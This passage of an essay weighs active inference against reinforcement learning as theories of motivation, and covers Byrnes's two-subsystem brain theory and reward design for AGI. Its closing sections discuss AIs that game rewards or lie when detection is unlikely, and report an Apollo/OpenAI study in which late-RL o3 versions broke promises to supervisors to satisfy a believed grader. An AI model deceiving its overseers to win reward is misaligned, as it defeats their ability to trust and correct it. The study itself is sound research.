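Even in that limit, the match depends on which version of active inference the agent uses. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard version is guaranteed to choose the reward-maximising action only when it plans a single step ahead. For example, a maze might have one corridor leading to a junction where a light shows whether a full meal lies to the left or the right, and another leading to a meal 60% as good. An agent that compares complete routes in advance expects any route through the first corridor to reach the full meal only half the time, so it chooses the smaller meal. An agent that plans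 to look at the light and then turn will always get the full meal. A newer, recursive version of active inference plans in this second way and maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent already knows how its world works and where the rewards are.

Beck said that active inference agents and RL agents can each be mapped onto the other with a suitable choice of reward function and inference method, and that any part of any physical system can be described as an optimal RL agent. If so, Leventov was wrong to claim that active inference is the more general of the two, and we can't learn much about lizards in particular from the equivalence.

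The equivalence shows that active inference can describe what an RL agent does. It doesn't establish what the neurons compute, which can affect behaviour. Suppose an illness raises the lizard's set temperature from 30 to 34 degrees overnight, and its habits depend only on its body temperature. A lizard trained with PPO has learned habits but no separate list of goals, so it would keep returning to its old spots until poor rewards retrained it. A lizard that consulted its preferences before each move would go straight to a warmer rock. An experimenter could tell the two apart, but not just from the fact that both keep their temperature steady.

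### Separate rules for belief and action

Byrnes argues that the same algorithm can't both change predictions to match the world and change the world to match predictions, because after an error the brain can observe what it should have predicted but not what it should have done.

In a comment, Byrnes added that a brain also needs to separate desires from beliefs to avoid wishful thinking. Someone who wants a full wallet but has an empty one could close the gap by earning money or by coming to believe that the wallet is full. People sometimes fool themselves, but Byrnes notes that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting a lot of cash. He thinks this is because the brain's model of the world learns from errors in predicting sensation, and the critic from errors in predicting reward, so learning corrects either one when it is too optimistic. In his view, FEP theorists make wishful thinking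 harder to explain by putting desires and beliefs into one framework.

Leventov replied that perception and action are too closely coupled to study separately. He quoted Anil Seth's argument that every action changes what we perceive, and that perception exists to guide action. He also compared the brain to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to spot them. Understanding the result requires studying how the two networks interact. The comparison supports Leventov's point about coupling, but it also helps Byrnes's case, since the two networks learn from opposite goals.

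Active inference separates beliefs from choices more than Byrnes's complaint suggests. In the algorithm that Barp and colleagues describe, the agent infers what a plan would lead to before scoring it. Variational free energy governs its beliefs, and expected free energy governs its choices. The agent doesn't need to be told the right action, because it can work out the consequences of each plan from its model. Wanting a full wallet also gives it no reason to believe that its wallet is full, provided that its preferences don't affect its predictions.

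### Wanting without expecting

Byrnes considers it obvious common sense that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. He thinks this is deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference, and says he has never seen anyone address the contradiction in a way that makes sense to him.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020), published before Byrnes made his case, criticises the idea that predictions can do everything desires do. On a common account of movement, someone reaches for a mug by predicting that their hand is already on it, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction comes true. For this to work, the brain must give the false prediction so much weight that evidence about the hand's real position can't correct it. But people can watch their hand as they reach and adjust when something knocks it off course,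 so they need separate states to represent where the hand is and where it should be.

Yon and colleagues also point to drug addicts who crave a substance they expect not to enjoy, and to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel driven to do things they believe have no effect. These cases separate desire from beliefs about enjoyment and effect, but not quite from the one Byrnes has in mind, because an addict may fully expect to take the drug. An urge to do something useless is also awkward for any theory in which people choose actions for their consequences, including many versions of RL.

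A small example shows how newer versions of active inference can separate wanting from expecting. Suppose a patient's prior preference gives recovery a probability of 0.9. Treatment A offers a 0.1 chance of recovery and treatment B a 0.3 chance, and the two are equally ambiguous. The risk of each is its divergence from the preference:

A: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats

B: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.03 nats

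The patient chooses B and still expects, with a probability of 0.7, not to recover. The patient uses the figure of 0.9 only as a standard for comparing the treatments, not as a forecast, and it can stay at 0.9 however bad the news gets.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, defend the theory along these lines. They grant that its equations contain no term called "desire", and say that models of motor control may not need one. But they argue that models of decision-making contain terms for both what an agent desires and how strongly. In the example, the patient desires recovery, and the preferred probability represents how strongly. Lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would shrink treatment B's advantage from 0.73 nats to 0.37. A standard objection to these theories is that an agent that only wanted to avoid failed predictions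 could sit in a dark room forever. Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains that critics and defenders misunderstand each other because the literature contains two theories. In the "optimistic" version, an agent keeps predicting that things will go well, despite contrary evidence, and acts to make the prediction true. A hungry agent leaves the dark room because it predicts a full stomach. The patient in the example would have to predict recovery with a probability of 0.9, and could not also register that the real chance is 0.3. Byrnes's objection succeeds against this version.

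In the "preference" version, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent stores its beliefs and preferences separately. Two probability tables, A and B, hold its beliefs about its observations and the effects of its actions, and a third, C, holds its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but has only ever found blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that such an agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary philosophical sense, associated with David Hume, in which beliefs alone don't move anyone to act.

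Byrnes's sources may partly explain why he found no answer. Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*, one of the books on his list, came out in 2013, before the preference version existed. But Friston and his colleagues are also partly responsible, because their 2015 paper defines preferred outcomes as those an agent expects, in advance, to bring about. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston likewise replace value with prior belief, and call this an "apparently strange move" for anyone who knows RL. Junker and colleagues argue that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, and that what the distribution does in the model matters more than its name. Their argument is convincing, but it means that the reply to Byrnes relies on the theory containing value, which its founders often say it has eliminated.

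Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction. In *The utilitarian brain*, they argue that how much a person values an outcome (its utility) cannot be reduced to how strongly they expect it. A student who will probably fail an exam may study anyway, and people have died for political causes that they knew were hopeless. Laboratories design cancer tests to avoid missing a tumour, even though most samples contain none, because a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm. They explicitly exempt models that include a prior preference distribution, so their criticism applies to the optimistic version and not to the patient above.

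They propose to score each action by two separate factors:

value = α × (expected utility − present utility) − β × (change in predicted outcomes)

Here β is a weight on prediction error, unrelated to the β in the lizard example, and the last term is the divergence between the predictions with and without the action. If the patient has a 0.1 chance of recovery without treatment and 0.3 with it, that divergence is 0.15 nats. An agent that cared only about prediction error would refuse treatment, because treatment makes the outcome less like what it expected. With equal weights, the patient accepts treatment if recovery is worth more than 0.77 units of utility. Researchers can use the proposal to ask which factor matters more in a given experiment. But both weights can vary with the situation, so the equation will fit almost any choice until someone finds a way to fix them in advance.

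The preprint *Born to Act* argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. It treats desire as a chain of inferences that starts with a person's emotional state and ends with how much weight to give each possible action. On this view, disorders such as depression are in some sense desired despite the suffering they cause. In contrast, the 2025 commentary *Predictive processing*, by van Lieshout, Friston and colleagues, uses the preference version. It analyses motivation by splitting expected free energy into the value of information and the value of getting preferred outcomes.

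### Whether a preference distribution is a reward function

If wants sit in a separate table as a preference distribution, it seems reasonable to infer that this distribution is a reward function under another name, together with a particular rule for using it. Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward function into a preference distribution by taking exponentials, and taking logarithms turns it back. Barp and colleagues say that the logarithm of the preferred probability corresponds to reward in RL. In one of their simulations, an agent in a T-shaped maze gets a preference score of +3 for the place with the reward, −3 for the place with a punishment and 0 elsewhere, which looks exactly like a reward function. Junker and colleagues make the weaker claim that the preference version resembles RL.

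The rule makes a difference, as it did for the owner looking for the cat. Suppose the patient could also choose treatments with a 0.90 or 0.99 chance of recovery:

| Chance of recovery | Risk if the preference is 0.9 (nats) | Risk if the preference is 0.999 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 5.89 |
| 0.30 | 1.03 | 4.22 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With a preference of 0.9, the patient would turn down a 99% chance of recovery for a 90% chance. No sensible patient would do this, and neither would an agent that maximised reward. Raising the preference to 0.999 fixes the problem here, but only by moving towards the limit in which active inference becomes ordinary reward maximisation. The ambiguity term is a more attractive difference from reward maximisation. In the maze, it leads the agent to check a coloured cue, which reveals where the reward is, before choosing an arm.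 But if a wrong turn were final, an agent that only maximised reward over two moves would also check the cue, because guessing would earn it zero on average.

Beck thinks that giving an AI a target distribution has a practical advantage over giving it a reward, because an AI told to maximise a reward such as ending world hunger might do something terrible to achieve it. He suggests training an AI to reproduce the distribution of actions and outcomes seen in human decisions, then shifting the outcomes towards better ones while holding the actions fixed. Byrnes is sympathetic to the aim but doubts the method. He argues that many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that an AI that invents new things will produce outcomes that don't appear in any human data.

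How an agent acquires its preferences also matters. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and others in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. They imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant, where it orders at random. By chance it eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it is the sort of creature that likes spaghetti, and orders it for the rest of its life. In the simulations, an agent that kept running into obstacles came to seek them out. When preferences and beliefs are learned from the same evidence by the same rule, the agent again wants what it expects, even though it stores the two in separate tables.

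People don't need repeated experience to dislike pain, and one bite can be enough for someone to learn that they dislike a dish. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need a different learning rule, probably one that uses separate signals of value, as reinforcement learning does. Most active inference models don't specify how preferences are learned, and the researcher fills in table C by hand.

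## Evidence for innate drives, and what Byrnes would have AGI designers copy

In Byrnes's own theory of motivation, the genome fills in an animal's preferences, since an animal has no researcher to do so. He explains how in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of the series he revised in January 2026.

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. The parts that do are the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. They make up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits the genome specifies. The genome also supplies the Learning Subsystem's algorithms and overall wiring, but not what it will learn.

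### Why the genome can't wire drives into the cortex

A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed before it could, so the genome specifies a connection from a detector for such blobs to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the detector can't be in the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to recognise expanding blobs, but which neurons do so depends on the individual mouse's experience, so genes can't specify a connection from those neurons in advance.

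The mouse therefore needs a second visual system that works without training, and it has one in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. Taste and smell also have separate pathways to each subsystem. Even in fruit flies, odour signals go to both the mushroom body, a learning centre, and the lateral horn. The neuroscientist David Linden cites such duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would build an AGI the same way.

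Hunger shows how the Steering Subsystem can also train the cortex. When an animal is undernourished, the NPY/AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus produce the sensation of hunger, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. These neurons also start rewarding the cortex for getting food. The cortex can then learn where food is and how to get it, which no genome could specify in advance. Byrnes thinks that human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar algorithms but learn different things largely because their brainstems reward different things, such as social status in humans and burying nuts in squirrels.

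This leaves a puzzle about desires that involve learned ideas. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, although her hypothalamus has no representation of colleagues or science. According to an essay in Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum, receive input from the learned model and learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. If certain thoughts regularly come just before crying, the assessor for crying strengthens its connections from the neurons active in those thoughts. The thoughts can then help to trigger crying. The essay presents the theory sympathetically but calls it "far from validated in its details".

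Prediction is therefore central to Byrnes's account of motivation too, but the assessors predict reactions that evolution has already fixed. This is why, after reading a book by Mark Solms, he complained in the 2023 post that FEP writers sometimes fail to distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. The bird detector and the visual cortex both fit a mouse to its surroundings, and one can describe them as improvements to its model of the world. But the detector improved over generations in which some mice were eaten, whereas the cortex can adjust after a single failed prediction. Leventov replied that good work on evolutionary learning under the FEP had begun to appear only in 2022.

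Much of this argument depends on the cortex starting out untrained. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as probable opponents, because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. He adds Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program, and anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining", which treats a newborn's cortex as a network that evolution has already partly trained. If they are right, some cortical neurons might have predictable roles from birth, and the genome could attach drives to them. Byrnes could then no longer use this argument to conclude that drives must come from outside the cortex, although the mouse's bird detector would still be in its brainstem.

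Byrnes also argues that a cortex that only predicts its input could learn what is, but not what ought to be. He appeals to Hume's law, which says that "ought" statements don't follow from "is" statements alone. As an example from AI, he says that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero.

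MuZero's designers built it to get all its motivation from reward, so the example can't establish that the cortex works the same way. Hume's law concerns which statements follow logically from others, whereas the question about the cortex is what causes people to act. The argument has some force against theories in which prediction alone motivates people, but none against the version of active inference that stores preferences separately, because those preferences supply the "ought".

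### Cell atlases and stimulation experiments

In 2023, several teams published the first atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort cells by which genes are active in them. They found thousands of distinct populations. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the greatest variety is in deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of the same types repeated many times. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 cell types.

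Chen and Macosko describe the difference as two scaling laws. In both, a region with N neurons has a number of cell types proportional to N^k. In learning regions k is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons, and in steering regions k is above 1. To illustrate with invented exponents, ten times as many neurons would mean twice as many types if k were 0.3 and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. They explain this by comparing the cortex to an artificial neural network, which engineers can enlarge without changing its code. The hypothalamus and brainstem are more like tax software, which needs separate code for each rule.

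This is roughly what one would expect if Byrnes were right, but it doesn't independently confirm his theory. The interpretation of the atlas data depends partly on him, though the data themselves do not. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

Having many cell types also need not mean having many drives. The retina, for example, has dozens of cell types because seeing requires many specialised computations. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated brainstem circuit is swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. A brainstem full of such reflexes would have many cell types even if it sent the cortex only a few kinds of reward. The thalamus further complicates the argument, because the atlases place it among the varied regions, but Chen and Macosko assign it to neither subsystem, and Byrnes treats it as the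 cortex's partner in prediction.

Experiments that activate particular cells are better evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe. According to Byrnes, researchers have had as much success finding small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting as finding ones that orchestrate aggression. The Asterisk essay also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a hypothalamic circuit in mice that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact after a reunion. These findings count against the idea that the hypothalamus handles only bodily needs while sociability comes from the cortex.

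Byrnes makes the much stronger claim that all human motivation, including the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. Chen and Macosko cite human cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or déjà vu. Déjà vu is not a drive, and in that case the stimulation was around the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus. An electrode in the hypothalamus can evidently affect the Learning Subsystem as well, so the human cases don't show where a feeling originates. The rodent experiments are more precise and can show that certain cells produce a motive, but they can't show that every motive comes from the Steering Subsystem.

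### Free energy accounts of the same circuits

Solms's work suggests that the FEP does not keep people from noticing this circuitry. In *The Hidden Spring*, one of the books on Byrnes's list of sources, he argues that feeling originates in the upper brainstem, not the cortex. He draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced several basic emotions to deep circuits that mammals share. Solms also adopts Friston's mathematics and treats feelings as an animal's way of registering whether its needs are being met, with rising free energy felt as unpleasant. Byrnes says that *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Solms, comes closer to his two-subsystem account than anything else he has seen in the literature. It divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains at nearly the same boundary as Byrnes does.

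Solms's work shows that a follower of Friston can give innate drives a central place, but this means only that the FEP is compatible with Byrnes's account of brain anatomy. Panksepp identified the circuits for these drives largely by stimulating animals' brains, and he didn't need the FEP to do it.

Fat tissue releases a hormone called leptin, which helps control body fat. When an animal loses fat, its leptin falls and the hunger neurons in its hypothalamus become more active. Byrnes calls this a feedback control system. An active inference theorist can instead give the animal a prior preference for a healthy amount of fat and say that it eats to bring its observations back in line with that preference. Both descriptions imply that an animal that has lost fat will eat more. The active inference description extends naturally to an animal that eats before a shortage, but engineers also build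 controllers that anticipate disturbances. Neither description is enough to work out which neurons respond to leptin, or that the same neurons dull pain.

### What to put in the reward function

Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to include a reward function, which its programmers could write however they wanted. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he illustrates how much this choice can matter with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were swapped, the same program would become expert at losing. Yet he estimates that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on how to maximise it. He finds a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study the cortex and striatum and neglect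 the hypothalamus.

Byrnes does not expect an AGI to have human kindness by default. Some drives, probably including curiosity, may be necessary for an AGI to learn at all, so its developers will have to include them. He thinks social drives are different, because high-functioning sociopaths understand science, language and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans, without the usual concern for others. If intelligence doesn't require compassion, developers can succeed without finding out how compassion works. They are likely to use whatever reward suits their purpose, such as an increase in a bank balance. He thinks the bank-balance reward would work until the AGI became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

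A programmer might want to penalise an AI for lying, but the penalty can apply only when something detects the lie, so in practice the AI is penalised for getting caught.

Byrnes's preferred starting point is to work out which parts of the human reward function make people kind. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes four social drives that he believes people have, and which of them he would keep:

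| Drive | What a person finds rewarding | Byrnes's choice for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend's pleasure | Adapt |
| Approval | A friend's good opinion of them | Adapt |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy's suffering | Leave out |
| Provocation | Annoying an enemy | Leave out |

He warns against copying even the first two exactly. An AGI moved only by sympathy might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. The desire for approval could prevent this, because in people it develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. But Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, and a superintelligence might have no real chance of being caught. He went back and forth for a long time on whether it would stay honest, and he presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

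Sympathy also has to be directed at the right targets. Byrnes thinks that people detect other people through innate cues such as faces, speech and soft touch. An AGI with similar cues might ignore human suffering or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. His proposal is a research programme and not yet a design to copy, because he has only a sketch of how these drives work in the brain. He says that testing the sketch will require much more experimental data.

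Leventov objected that reward is not a fundamental concept for AI safety, because it applies to RL agents but not to language models, which he also considered agents. The objection limits the scope of Byrnes's claim but doesn't refute it, because the machines Byrnes discusses have a reward function by definition. The Asterisk essay acknowledges the same limit, stating that Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can become AGI without a brain-like design.

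Beck's alternative was to train an AI to imitate human decisions and then adjust the outcomes. He admitted that human-like actions might not be able to reach some outcomes, and suggested shifting the target slightly, retraining and repeating. Besides the problems of invisible actions and new inventions, Byrnes objected that observers often can't tell a deliberate movement from an accidental one. He also doubted that an AI could come to understand the world better than people do without trial and error, which would mean using RL again.

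### How far the analogy reaches language models

Developers of language models already do something like the first step of Beck's proposal. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and it then uses those predictions to produce text. Some of the human text records reasoning, so it shows a few of the mental actions that worried Byrnes. Developers then apply RL, often by rewarding answers that a computer can check.

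Pretraining also complicates the argument about "is" and "ought". In the discussion of his July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes notes that a pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If the model can use tools, this prediction can become a real action directed at a goal. A system that only learned to predict can therefore acquire something like a goal, although people with innate drives wrote the text it learned from. The model does what it predicts, much as some versions of active inference say people do. Byrnes considers this a very strange way to produce behaviour and says nothing in biology resembles it.

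The post argues that imitation contributes far more to language models' abilities than RL does. In Byrnes's made-up example, pretraining raises the chance of solving a problem from almost nothing to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits. RL then raises it to 90%, a 900-fold increase worth about 10 bits (log₂ 900). He also points out that models' written reasoning remains mostly readable, though RL alone would do nothing to keep it that way.

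This matters to Byrnes because he expects imitation to give a model roughly human faults and virtues, and RL to make it pursue reward ruthlessly. On his view, more RL dilutes the niceness that came from imitation. A reader objected that counting bits is a poor way to judge alignment, since a model's goals may take up few bits and still matter more than the many facts it knows. Byrnes basically agreed.

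An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, also from July 2026, measured something close to this dilution. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

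| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar on average across 14 coding evaluations, although its strength varied. These results support Byrnes's claim about the direction RL pushes a model. They don't show that reward had become the model's ultimate goal, because Højmark and colleagues also count models that please a grader to achieve some other goal. The results also matter for Byrnes's plan to adapt the approval drive, since a model that wants a grader's approval may lie to get it.

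Byrnes focuses mainly on brain-like AGI because he doubts that language models will reach AGI. In January 2026, he wrote that they were far from able to found a company and run it for years without human help. In July, he said that they would never be able to do a certain kind of "figuring things out" that people can, but he gave no argument for this. Neither remark is a reliable guide to what later models can do, because the field changes within months.

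The o3 results make Byrnes's interest in reward functions relevant even if he is wrong about those limits. A reader of his 2025 essay had already argued that language models need the same research, because developers use RL to shape the models' behaviour but rarely compare the effects of different reward functions.
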